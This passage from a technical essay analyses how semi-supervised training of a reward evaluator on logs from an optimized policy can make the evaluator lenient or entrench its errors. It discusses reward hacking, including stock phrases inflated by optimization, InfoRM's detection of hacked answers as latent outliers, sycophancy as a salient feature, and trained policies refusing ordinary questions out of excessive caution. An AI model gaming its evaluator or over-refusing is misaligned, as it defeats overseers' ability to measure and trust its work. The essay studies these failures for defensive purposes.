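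This helps the company only if the experts themselves declined to judge, because the models in these papers make the chance of a missing label depend on the true uncertainty of the verdict. Wang and colleagues mention active learning as one source of selective labels. In active learning, software requests labels for the cases where the current classifier's output is most uncertain. But the software selects those cases by the evaluator's logits, which the company already knows, so the pattern of missing labels adds no information about the experts' boundary.

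Most of the million logs are unlabelled because nobody requested a label for them. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Wang and McLachlan, 2025) interprets entropy minimization as relying on an implicit assumption that unlabelled data concentrate in ambiguous regions. Packed logs fit that description, but they lie near the evaluator's boundary because training put them there, whether or not an expert would find them hard to judge.

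### The force on the boundary

How the entropy term moves the threshold is a short calculation. With q = σ(z), the derivative of the entropy with respect to q is −log(q/(1 − q)), which equals −z. The derivative of q with respect to z is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z · σ′(z),

an identity that Zhou and colleagues also prove as a lemma. Raising b by a small amount lowers every logit by w times that amount, so the average entropy rises with b at the rate w · E[zσ′(z)], where E is the average over the logs. Gradient descent on λ times this entropy therefore moves the threshold by an amount proportional to

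−λ · w · E[zσ′(z)].

A log just past the threshold has a positive z and lowers the threshold, which makes the evaluator more lenient. A log just short of the threshold raises it, which makes the evaluator stricter. In both cases the threshold moves away from the log, and this is how the method gets it out of dense regions.

The force zσ′(z) is zero for a log exactly on the boundary. It is 0.12 at a logit of 0.5, peaks at 0.224 near z = 1.54, and falls to 0.07 at z = 4 and 0.01 at z = 6. As the threshold moves away from a log that starts at 0.5, the log's logit rises, so the force from it grows until the logit reaches about 1.54 and then weakens.

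The direction of the average force, E[zσ′(z)], depends on how the company trained the policy. With the normal distribution of logits from the previous section and w = 1, most logs are clear rejections before any optimization, and the force is −0.13, which makes the evaluator stricter. When the company rewards the logit itself, the force is zero at β = 1/3, where the logs are centred on the boundary and those on either side cancel out. At β = 0.2 it is +0.17, which makes the evaluator more lenient. With a pass-or-fail reward at R/β = 10, nearly all the logs push the evaluator towards leniency, but the force is only +0.06 because most of them lie very close to the threshold.

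An evaluator usually learns its slope w as well. The average entropy changes with w at the rate −E[z²σ′(z)]/w, which is negative unless every log lies exactly on the boundary, so the entropy term raises w. A log half a unit above the threshold has an acceptance probability of 0.62 at w = 1, 0.88 at w = 4 and 0.98 at w = 8. The log is accepted each time and no expert has provided new evidence, but a user reading the probability would conclude that the evaluator had become much more confident. The expert labels limit the increase in w only if the evaluator gets some of them wrong or the experts disagree.

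### One update in a small example

The force determines which way the threshold moves, but how far it moves before the labels stop it depends on where the labels lie, as a second toy model shows. The results below are calculated from that model, not measured.

Let the slope be fixed at w = 1. Half of the expert labels are acceptances at x = 4, and the other half are rejections at x = −4. Every log is at x = 1. Training minimizes the average loss on the labels plus λ = 0.5 times the average entropy of the logs. With 500 labels and a million logs, this corresponds to λ = 0.00025 in Grandvalet and Bengio's version, which uses sums instead of averages, so the logs have a fairly modest weight.

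Without the logs, symmetry would keep the threshold at 0. With them, it settles where the two forces balance:

σ(−4 − b) − σ(b − 4) = (1 − b) · σ′(1 − b).

The left side is the labels' contribution, which opposes moving the boundary, and the right side is the logs' contribution, which favours moving it. (λ = 0.5 cancels the factor of one half that comes from having half the labels on each side of the boundary.) The solution is b = −2.10, which raises the evaluator's acceptance probability for the logs from 0.73 to 0.96. The probability for an answer at x = −2 rises from 0.12 to 0.52, so that answer now passes, although no expert has judged any answer between −4 and 4.

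If half of the labels stay at ±4, but a quarter are acceptances at 0.5 and a quarter are rejections at −0.5, the threshold moves only to −0.89, less than half as far as before. The labels near the boundary limit the movement more because the evaluator's predictions for them are uncertain, so a small shift raises their loss noticeably. The loss on labels at ±4 barely changes until the threshold has moved a long way towards them.

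The position of the labels also affects whether the company would notice. With all labels at ±4, the updated evaluator still classifies every one correctly, so a company that chose λ by the error rate on held-out labels would see no reason to reduce it. The average loss on the labels rises from 0.018 to 0.071, so a company that looked at the loss could detect a change. With half of the labels at ±0.5, the evaluator misclassifies the rejections at −0.5, and the error rate on the labels rises to 25 per cent. Cross-validation protected Grandvalet and Bengio's method from misleading clusters in the experiment described earlier, but it can only do so if some labels lie in the region the evaluator misclassifies.

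With all labels at ±4, the forces also balance at b = 2.75, and training ends there if the threshold starts above 1.21. The evaluator then rejects the logs it would otherwise have accepted. In the toy model, a small difference in the initial threshold can therefore decide whether the logs make the evaluator lenient or strict. *Entropy Regularization* notes that the criterion generally has several local optima, and probably more as λ and the number of unlabelled examples grow.

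If the slope is free to grow, a few correct labels on either side of the boundary would be enough to hold it in place, although the evaluator would become almost certain about everything else. *Entropy Regularization* proves that if a flat boundary can separate the labelled examples, then, as the permitted slope goes to infinity, the best solution is the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example, labelled or not. With labels at ±4 and logs at 1, the threshold goes to −1.5, the midpoint between −4 and 1. Adding labels at ±0.5 moves it back to 0. The theorem does not apply if the experts' verdicts on similar answers conflict, since no boundary then separates them.

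All of these shifts depend on the logs having a modest weight. If the slope is fixed at 1, the labels are at ±4 and λ = 1 in the version with sums, the million logs move the threshold to about −9.7. The evaluator then accepts the answers at −4, which the experts rejected, with probability 0.997.

### Pseudo-labels and confidence cut-offs

Pseudo-labelling replaces the entropy term with ordinary training on the evaluator's own labels. In the usual loop, described in *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), a classifier trains on the labelled examples, labels the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, adds them to the training set and trains again, repeating until nothing is left to add. The confidence cut-off is often fixed, for example at 0.8 or 0.95.

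Entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling are closely related. The training algorithm in *Entropy Regularization* fills in each missing label with a sharpened version of the current prediction, whose logit is z/(1 − λ). A log with z = 1 has an acceptance probability of 0.73, and at λ = 0.5 its filled-in label is 0.88. At λ = 1 the label becomes a plain "accept", and the method is self-training. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) connects the two through the loss on a pseudo-labelled example, which is −log of the larger class probability. This quantity is a kind of entropy called min-entropy, so the paper counts pseudo-labelling among the methods that implicitly rely on the cluster assumption.

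A pseudo-label pushes the boundary in the same direction as the entropy term, but with a different strength. For an accepted log, the derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), so the force equals one minus the confidence. Without a cut-off, the force is strongest at the boundary, where the confidence is 0.5 and the entropy term exerts no force. A confidence cut-off of 0.8 limits the force to 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.95 limits it to 0.05.

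On the logit scale, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to log 4 = 1.39 and a confidence of 0.95 to log 19 = 2.94. Outputs packed near the boundary are well below both values and have no effect. The table gives the expected number of pseudo-labels per million logs under the normal model of the previous section.

| Logs | "Accept" at 0.8 | "Reject" at 0.8 | "Accept" at 0.95 | "Reject" at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
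| Reference policy | 6 | 947,000 | 0 | 522,000 |
| Logit reward, β = 1/3 | 83,000 | 83,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Logit reward, β = 0.2 | 730,000 | 350 | 172,000 | 0 |
| Pass-or-fail reward, R/β = 10 | 4,100 | 31,000 | 1 | 17,000 |

In the last row, about 97 per cent of the logged outputs pass the evaluator, yet most of the pseudo-labels are rejections because the outputs that passed are too close to the threshold to count as confident. The pseudo-labels come mainly from the few outputs that remained around −3 after optimization. At a cut-off of 0.8, the rejections push the threshold up more than twice as strongly as the acceptances push it down. So entropy minimization makes the evaluator more lenient, while pseudo-labelling on the same logs makes it slightly stricter.

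With the logit reward at β = 0.2, the two methods agree. At a cut-off of 0.8, nearly three-quarters of the logs become positive examples and hardly any become negative. The policy has moved its outputs to high logits because the reward favoured them, and the evaluator now trains on these outputs as if experts had accepted them.

The usual argument for a cut-off is that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary, so confident predictions are safe to train on. Amini and colleagues note that a very high cut-off relies heavily on the confidence scores, which a small labelled sample may have biased. Optimization gives a stronger reason to doubt confident predictions. A policy that maximizes the logit favours answers that the evaluator scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake, so the evaluator's confident mistakes may be much more common in the logs than among the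 reference policy's answers.

Confidence appears to be a poor guide even without an optimizer. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) cites findings that modern deep networks are systematically overconfident, and that their confidence matches their accuracy less well when the data change. The data do change when the logs come from an optimized policy. Semi-supervised training may add to the problem. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) observes that it makes a classifier's confidence less accurate, and lists overconfident predictions, which low-entropy training favours, among the main causes. The growing slope has the same effect in the one-dimensional model. As w rises, logs that were below the confidence cut-off move above it and receive pseudo-labels, although their position relative to the threshold is unchanged.

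Biased labels and a fixed confidence cut-off can reinforce each other, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*. They labelled many examples of some classes and few of others in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They then trained FixMatch, which gives an unlabelled image a pseudo-label only if the confidence exceeds 0.95. Its average confidence was above 0.95 on images from the frequently labelled classes and below 0.05 on images from the rarely labelled ones. Most of the pseudo-labels went to the frequently labelled classes, and FixMatch ended up more biased than its original labels.

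Hu and colleagues respond by lowering the cut-off for classes that the model rarely predicts. They knew that the unlabelled photographs were evenly spread over the ten classes, so a shortage of predictions for one class had to be an error. An evaluator that rarely predicts "reject" may be making the same error, or the policy may have stopped writing bad answers. Lowering the cut-off for rejections helps in the first case but creates false rejections in the second.

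### If the packed outputs are good

The shift towards leniency may be a correction, if the policy has learned to write better answers and the original evaluator was too hesitant about them. In the example with labels at ±4, suppose the experts' true boundary lies at −2. The answers at x = 1 are then good, and moving the threshold from 0 to −2.1 puts it within 0.1 of the true boundary.

Suppose instead that the true boundary is at 2. The answers at x = 1 are now bad, and the update has made the evaluator more confident in accepting them. The expert labels at ±4 and the logs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must return the same threshold for both. This group of answers may exist only because the evaluator's threshold was at 0, so the cluster assumption offers little help in choosing between the two cases.

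In an intermediate case, the evaluator's probabilities are already exactly correct for the reference policy, so experts accept 60 per cent of the answers to which it gives 0.6. Exponential tilting preserves the relative odds of answers with equal logits, so experts would still accept 60 per cent of the answers at that logit after optimization, and the evaluator would need no correction. With the pass-or-fail reward, the average acceptance probability among the passing answers is 0.57, so experts would reject 43 per cent of them. Minimizing entropy nevertheless pushes the evaluator to score all of them as clear acceptances. This lowers a threshold that was already correct and lets through answers that experts would reject more often than not.

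Expert labels could distinguish these cases, but perhaps almost none of the company's 500 are relevant. Nearly all of the new outputs lie above the threshold. The reference policy's answers passed the evaluator about once in 740 attempts, so if the 500 labelled answers came from that policy, on average fewer than one of them lies above the threshold.

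## Clusters created by optimization and the labels they receive

The calculations so far describe answers only by their logits. Answers also differ in format, length and wording, and an evaluator may reward these features whether or not experts care about them. For example, people who compare answers often prefer the more detailed one, so a reward model trained on their choices can come to favour length itself, as Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *InfoRM*.

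Training against such an evaluator can make a rare feature common. Suppose one in a hundred of the reference policy's answers ends with a certain stock phrase, which adds one logit to an answer's score and is unrelated to everything else the evaluator scores. Exponential tilting then multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 this is a factor of 148, which raises the share of answers with the phrase from 1 to 60 per cent. If the phrase adds two logits, the factor is 22,000, and a phrase that occurs in one reference answer in a thousand appears in 96 per cent of the logged answers.

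Whether these answers also form a separate cluster depends on how the evaluator represents them. A one-logit bonus would barely separate them from other answers by logit, but a fixed format or phrase may shift the rest of the representation much further. The narrowing of outputs described earlier would make the group even denser.

The experts have seen few answers from this group. If the 500 labelled answers came from the reference policy, about five of them contain the one-in-a-hundred phrase, while 600,000 of the million logs do. For the one-in-a-thousand phrase, there is a 61 per cent chance that no labelled answer contains it. In that case, Rigollet's rule would reject the whole group by default. Entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling have no such default, so they would extend the evaluator's current classification across the group.

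In the toy model with the logit reward at β = 0.2, answers with the one-in-a-hundred phrase have an average logit of 3. About 95 per cent of them pass a confidence cut-off of 0.8, so pseudo-labelling turns about 570,000 of them into examples of good answers. Each example increases the weight that the evaluator gives to the phrase, as does the entropy term, even though the only expert evidence about the phrase is still five labels.

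### Uniformly bad groups and mixed groups

The answers in a cluster created by optimization may all be bad. If the evaluator rewarded padding and the policy learned to repeat itself, experts would reject practically every answer in the cluster. The cluster assumption would hold, because the answers share a label, but the learner would have given them the wrong one.

A cluster created by optimization may contain both good and bad answers, in which case no single label is right and the cluster assumption fails. Refusals are a plausible example. A polite refusal is a good answer to someone who wants help with a crime but a bad answer to someone who wants a recipe. If the evaluator's representation mostly reflects the answer's wording, both refusals fall in the same cluster. A learner that labels the whole cluster good will accept the useless refusals, and one that labels it bad will penalize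 the proper ones.

A uniformly bad group is much easier to repair than a mixed one. If experts reject ten answers drawn at random from a group, as much as a quarter of it could still be good, but an even mixture is very unlikely. Relabelling the whole group as bad would then remove most of the error. In a group with 60 per cent good answers, ten verdicts would all agree less than 1 per cent of the time, so the experts would almost always discover that it is mixed. The evaluator would still have to learn to tell the good answers from the bad ones, and the number of labels this takes depends on how subtle the difference is.

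Mixed verdicts can also arise when experts split 60 to 40 over every answer. Rigollet's definition of the cluster assumption would then be satisfied, because every answer in the group has the same majority verdict. The company can tell these situations apart by asking several experts about the same answer.

### Reward-hacked answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues found something close to a uniformly bad group while studying reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting an evaluator's mistakes. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a fairly short list of numbers before scoring it. Training maximizes

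I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X stands for the answers, S for their compressed representations and Y for the human ranking. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever predicts the ranking, and the second discards the rest. This design is called an information bottleneck, and β here sets the strength of the compression, not the price of KL divergence.

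The 2024 paper trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and compared its answers with the reference policy's in InfoRM's latent space of compressed representations. GPT-4 flagged answers that repeated themselves badly, refused ordinary questions out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across 16 datasets, the flagged answers were mostly outliers, well away from the reference policy's answers.

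The Cluster Separation Index measures this separation. It groups the trained policy's answers with DBSCAN, an algorithm that searches for dense regions, then multiplies the size of each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest reference answer and adds up the products. A cluster of 900 answers at a distance of 0.1 contributes 90, while a cluster of 100 answers at a distance of 5 contributes 500. On a dataset of helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

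Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the analysis with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. They measured how far an answer lies from the reference policy's answers by the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where s is the answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's representations. The formula measures distance in units of the reference answers' own spread. Suppose that these answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independently. An answer that lies one unit from the centre then has D = 1 in the first direction and D = 10 in the second.

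If the reference representations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives every answer a p-value, the probability that a reference answer would lie at least as far out. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01. With 128 dimensions, one of the two sizes that Miao and colleagues considered, a typical reference answer has D = 11.3 and the cut-off is 13.0. A policy that still answered like the reference policy would have a MOP of about 0.01, but this baseline is only nominal because Miao and colleagues filter out extreme reference answers to make the remaining ones roughly normal.

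When policies were trained against an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. The answers that GPT-4 flagged had much larger distances than the trained policy's other answers, which stayed close to the reference policy's answers. Miao and colleagues report this pattern for all four models on all 15 datasets.

A language model labelled the answers by checking for three known faults. It would probably miss an answer that is fluent, relevant and wrong, so the results are weak evidence of where such answers lie. A large D also does not show that the flagged answers lie close together, since two answers equally far out in opposite directions have the same distance. The Cluster Separation Index is better evidence of grouping, because DBSCAN normally leaves isolated points out of its clusters.

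The pattern also depends heavily on the representation. The 2024 paper notes only a weak correlation between outliers and reward hacking in reward models without the bottleneck. In 2025, Miao and colleagues again found that an ordinary reward model's latent space was more dispersed and that its outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Even in InfoRM's space, flagged and normal answers overlapped heavily under plain Euclidean distance. The same answers could therefore form a separate, mostly bad group in one representation and belong to a mixed group in another, and a company with an ordinary evaluator should expect the mixed group.

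Even when the bad answers form a separate cluster, their separation does not determine which label they should get. The ordinary reward model presumably scored them highly, since the policy had learned to raise that score. A semi-supervised learner that starts from this model would therefore label the whole cluster as good.

It may be better to stop the group from forming. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D from the reward while training the policy. With Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty in 39 per cent of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16 per cent, and the rest were ties. But the penalty applies to every unfamiliar kind of answer, so it would also discourage a good answer unlike anything the reference policy writes.

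### Planted features

Without labels, a learner tends to find whichever grouping is most prominent. The clearest demonstrations concern contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced for finding out what a language model represents as true. CCS presents each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's internal activations. A probe, which is a small classifier on these activations, turns them into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true. Training minimizes the sum, over all questions, of

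[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes uncertain predictions, much as the entropy term does. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero when either is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero on every question, which is the best possible loss. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can represent them.

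Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which feature training finds. They took film reviews, which a probe should sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, every unsupervised method fell to chance accuracy (50 per cent) on the reviews. Two standard methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did the same with perfect accuracy in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

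In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion itself. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her view several times.

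In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She never stated an opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers for companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

A supervised classifier trained on the same activations worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, and labels were enough to find it. The company has an advantage over CCS because it can use labels, but five labelled answers with the stock phrase are weak evidence about whether the phrase matters.

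Optimization can make a feature nearly as prominent as the words that Farquhar and colleagues planted by hand. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, and a feature present in a share s of the answers has a variance of s(1 − s). The phrase that appears in one in a hundred of the reference policy's answers has a variance of 0.01 there. The variance rises to 0.24 when the phrase appears in 60 per cent of the logs, close to the maximum of 0.25 that the planted words reached by appearing in half of the prompts. If training continues until 99 per cent of answers contain the phrase, the variance falls back to 0.01 and the phrase no longer splits the logs into two large groups. Pooling logs from early and late in training would restore the split.

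Researchers still build on CCS, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), but prominent features remain a problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting features to a set of school mathematics problems. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with a sycophancy feature, but stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with a punctuation feature and within 2 with a grammatical tense feature. The paper suggests that the results differ because sycophancy is more salient to the language model.

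In the paper, most methods also labelled examples by the more salient feature even when the prompt asked about another one. This held for methods that learn from labelled easy examples and then classify harder ones, which is closer to the company's situation. Sycophancy is a more worrying distraction than a planted "Banana" because a policy trained for approval may well produce it unprompted.

### Labels from an older policy

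The simplest case of mixed groups is the 50-dimensional experiment by Grandvalet and Bengio described earlier. The true boundary cuts each cluster in half, so any method that gives each cluster one label is wrong half the time. In both clusters, the difference between the two coordinates that decide the class is centred on zero. The density along that direction is therefore highest at the true boundary, the reverse of what low-density separation assumes.

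With 50 labelled examples, entropy minimization had an error of 8.7 per cent using 50 unlabelled examples and 7.2 per cent using 1,500. A method that spreads labels between neighbouring points had an error near 50 per cent throughout, no better than guessing. The number of dimensions explains part of that error, since the method already had an error between 21 and 30 per cent when the clusters matched the classes.

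In a variant where the clusters matched the classes, Grandvalet and Bengio drew 2 per cent of the examples from a distribution ten times as wide. These outliers made the mixture model do worse than ordinary logistic regression at every sample size. Adding unlabelled data helped the mixture model at first and then harmed it, while entropy minimization kept improving.

Grandvalet and Bengio's photographs of faces may contain natural clusters with mixed labels. The task was to recognize seven emotions in 375 pictures, with several pictures of each person. Methods that relied on nearby examples had error rates of 63 to 64 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for entropy minimization. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that the nearest picture often showed the same person with a different expression.

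Cross-validation could protect entropy minimization from the misleading clusters because the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution. The labelled examples in each cluster were split evenly between the two classes, so a boundary between the clusters would have produced obvious errors on held-out labels.

The company's labels offer much less protection. Suppose experts would reject every answer with the one-in-a-hundred phrase and the updated evaluator accepts them all. The evaluator is wrong on 60 per cent of the logs but on only about five of the 500 labelled answers, which adds about one percentage point to the validation error. If the entropy term lowers the error on the other labelled answers by two points, cross-validation will favour keeping the term.

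Weighting the labels to match the logs does not help much. Each of the five relevant labels would count 60 times, and each of the others about 0.4 times. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², would then be about 14, so the 500 labels would be about as useful as 14 fresh ones for estimating the error on the logs. To restore the protection that Grandvalet and Bengio had, the company needs expert labels on answers drawn from the optimized policy.

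Miao and colleagues' 2025 results give an example of how little can be learned from older labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model agreed with held-out human preferences slightly more often than InfoRM did, by 74.7 to 74.4 per cent on helpfulness and 73.6 to 73.2 on harmlessness. A company choosing by these labels would have picked the ordinary model. Yet GPT-4 preferred the answers of the policy trained against InfoRM by 71 to 13 per cent on helpfulness prompts and 70 to 6 on harmlessness prompts. InfoRM led on four benchmarks from other sources, but only by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

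The comparison is indirect because it measures the policies' performance, not the reward models' accuracy on the policies' outputs. The result also depends on how hard the policy optimizes. With a KL penalty, the policy trained against the ordinary reward model still lost on helpfulness but won on harmlessness by 38 to 30 per cent.

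## Consistency regularization and the spread of labels between neighbouring outputs

Entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling treat each log separately. Consistency regularization compares a log with altered versions of itself and trains the evaluator to give them all the same verdict. An altered text answer might be a paraphrase, the same points in a different order, or a list in place of a paragraph. In an example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a paraphrase turns the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Shark and dolphin". The two should get the same verdict whether or not the answer is good, so the company can apply the method to all its logs without asking an expert.

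Let B(x) be the set of altered versions of an answer x, and let G(x) be the evaluator's verdict on x. The consistency loss is

R(G) = P( G(x′) ≠ G(x) for some x′ in B(x) ),

the share of answers for which at least one alteration changes the verdict. Practical versions often penalize the difference in score between an answer and a single alteration. An evaluator that accepts everything has a consistency loss of zero, so training also needs expert labels or pseudo-labels.

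### How a label travels

Suppose experts accepted an answer x₀, and x₁ is a logged answer nobody has read. Call two answers neighbours if some text z is an altered version of both. If x₀ and x₁ are neighbours, a consistent evaluator gives z the same verdict as both, so it accepts x₁. If x₂ is a neighbour of x₁, the evaluator accepts x₂ for the same reason. After enough steps, it may accept an answer that has almost nothing in common with x₀.

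The label need not weaken along the way. Let sᵢ be the evaluator's score for answer i in the chain and y the expert's score for the first answer. With a squared penalty, training minimizes

(s₀ − y)² + α · Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)².

Every term is zero when all the scores equal y, for any α > 0 and any chain length. A sufficiently flexible evaluator, trained for long enough, would therefore give the thousandth answer a score of y, as if an expert had assigned it.

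If experts rejected the answer at the far end of the chain, the verdict must change somewhere along it. The consistency loss grows with the number of answers near that change, so it is lowest when the change falls where answers are rare. If the chain has a gap, a change there adds nothing to the loss. Consistency regularization therefore relies on low-density separation, as entropy minimization does.

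In the toy model of logits, if an alteration can move an answer by up to 0.1 in either direction, the consistency loss is the share of logs within 0.1 of the threshold. With the pass-or-fail reward at R/β = 10 and the threshold at 0, this share is 27 per cent, and nearly all of these logs lie just above the threshold. Lowering the threshold to −0.1 reduces the loss to 0.004 per cent and changes the verdict on only about 17 of a million logs. The consistency loss therefore makes the evaluator more lenient, as the entropy term does on these logs, but it has almost no further effect once the threshold reaches the sparse strip below 0.

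### When neighbours correct mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that consistency can remove errors from pseudo-labels under two conditions. The first condition, expansion, requires small groups of answers to have many neighbours. Let N(V) be the set of all neighbours of the answers in a set V, including V itself, and let Pᵢ be the distribution of answers in class i (here, good or bad). The distribution satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

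Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · Pᵢ(V), 1 }.

If c = 6, for example, a group containing 5 per cent of all good answers must have a neighbourhood containing at least 30 per cent of them.

The second condition, separation, requires that at most a share μ of answers have an altered version that experts would judge differently. Formally, R(G*) ≤ μ, where G* gives each answer its true verdict, the one experts would give.

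The pseudo-labels come from an earlier evaluator, G_pl. Let ā be its error rate on good answers or on bad answers, whichever is higher. Theorem 4.3 assumes that ā is below 1/3 and that (ā, c̄)-expansion holds for some c̄ > 3, and it sets c = min{1/ā, c̄}. The new evaluator Ĝ minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its consistency loss. Its true error then satisfies

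Err(Ĝ) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(G_pl) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

Suppose the earlier evaluator is wrong about 10 per cent of the good answers and 10 per cent of the bad ones, c̄ = 6 and μ = 0.01. Then c = min{10, 6} = 6, and the bound is 0.4 × 0.10 + 2.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. The error falls from 10 per cent to at most 6.4 per cent without new expert labels. If μ is 0.025 or more, the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

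A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,000 good answers and the earlier evaluator wrongly rejected 100 of them. If a fully consistent new evaluator still rejects 50 of those 100, it must also reject their neighbours. With c = 6, the neighbourhood contains at least 300 answers, of which at most 100 have wrong pseudo-labels, so the new evaluator would contradict at least 200 correct ones. Accepting all 1,000 answers would contradict only the 100 wrong pseudo-labels, so training favours the correct solution.

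The theorem is about the distribution of all answers the policy could write, but a finite set of logs may contain almost no neighbouring answers, so the evaluator has to generalize across the gaps. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) suggests the set of fluent paraphrases as a neighbourhood for text. It also relaxes the consistency requirement. Its bounds require that, for most answers, the evaluator gives most neighbours the same verdict as the answer itself, so they still hold if a few alterations change the verdict.

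### The conditions on optimized logs

Packing can raise μ sharply. If the experts' boundary coincides with the evaluator's threshold and alterations again move an answer by up to 0.1, μ is 0.09 per cent for the reference policy. With the logit reward, it is 8 per cent at β = 1/3 and 1.1 per cent at β = 0.2. With the pass-or-fail reward at R/β = 10, it is 27 per cent, which adds 66 percentage points to the error bound at c = 6. The bound is then almost uninformative, although consistency training might still work.

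If the experts' boundary is far from the packed answers, μ may be small, but many pseudo-labels may be wrong. The limit of one third on ā applies to each class separately. If 5 per cent of the policy's answers are bad and the evaluator accepts half of them, only 2.5 per cent of all answers get a wrong pseudo-label this way, but ā is 0.5, so the theorem does not apply. A policy trained against the evaluator learns to write the bad answers that the evaluator accepts, so ā may well exceed the limit early in training.

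Expansion fails in an isolated cluster created by optimization if every pseudo-label in it is wrong. If V is the whole cluster, it has no neighbours outside itself, so N(V) = V and c can be at most 1, below the required 3. An evaluator that keeps all the wrong labels agrees with every pseudo-label in the cluster and is perfectly consistent there. Both parts of the training objective are zero on these answers, so training does not correct the wrong labels.

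When chains of neighbours connect all the answers in an isolated cluster, a fully consistent evaluator must give them all the same label. If the pseudo-labels are mixed, the majority label fits them best. In a cluster where every answer is bad, the evaluator therefore labels every answer correctly if 30 per cent of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but incorrectly if 70 per cent are wrong. This resembles Rigollet's majority vote, except that the votes are the earlier evaluator's pseudo-labels instead of experts' labels.

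Confidence cut-offs cause a further difficulty because they leave some answers without a pseudo-label. Lang and colleagues show that Theorem 4.3, adapted to this setting, needs pseudo-labels on at least two thirds of the data. In the toy model, a cut-off of 0.8 gives pseudo-labels to 73 per cent of the logs under the logit reward at β = 0.2, but to only 3.5 per cent under the pass-or-fail reward. Their own bounds have no minimum coverage, but they require answers without pseudo-labels to have enough neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. The neighbours of a packed answer are mostly other packed answers, which have no pseudo-labels either.

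The company could connect an isolated cluster to the rest of the data by allowing larger alterations. If a stock phrase defines the cluster, deleting it may turn the cluster's answers into ordinary ones, some of which experts have judged. Wei and colleagues point out that larger alterations enlarge neighbourhoods and so improve expansion. But larger alterations are also more likely to change what an expert would say, which raises μ.

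### Chains of policy checkpoints

Logs from earlier stages of training can also fill the gap if the company stores outputs from a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy. In the toy model with the logit reward, the mean logit moves from −3 to 2 by the time β reaches 0.2. The first and last distributions overlap by only 1.2 per cent, but if the mean moves between them in ten equal steps, each distribution overlaps the next by 80 per cent. The combined logs then form a chain from the region where experts have labelled answers to a region where they have labelled none. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to what it calls overlap data points, and outputs from intermediate checkpoints might play a similar role.

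Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied how to use such a chain. Their method, gradual self-training, begins with a classifier h₀ trained on labelled examples. At step t, the previous classifier labels a new set of unlabelled examples Sₜ, and a new classifier trains on those labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the update as

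hₜ = argmin over f of Σ ℓ( f(x), hₜ₋₁(x) ),

where the sum runs over the examples in Sₜ and ℓ is the training loss.

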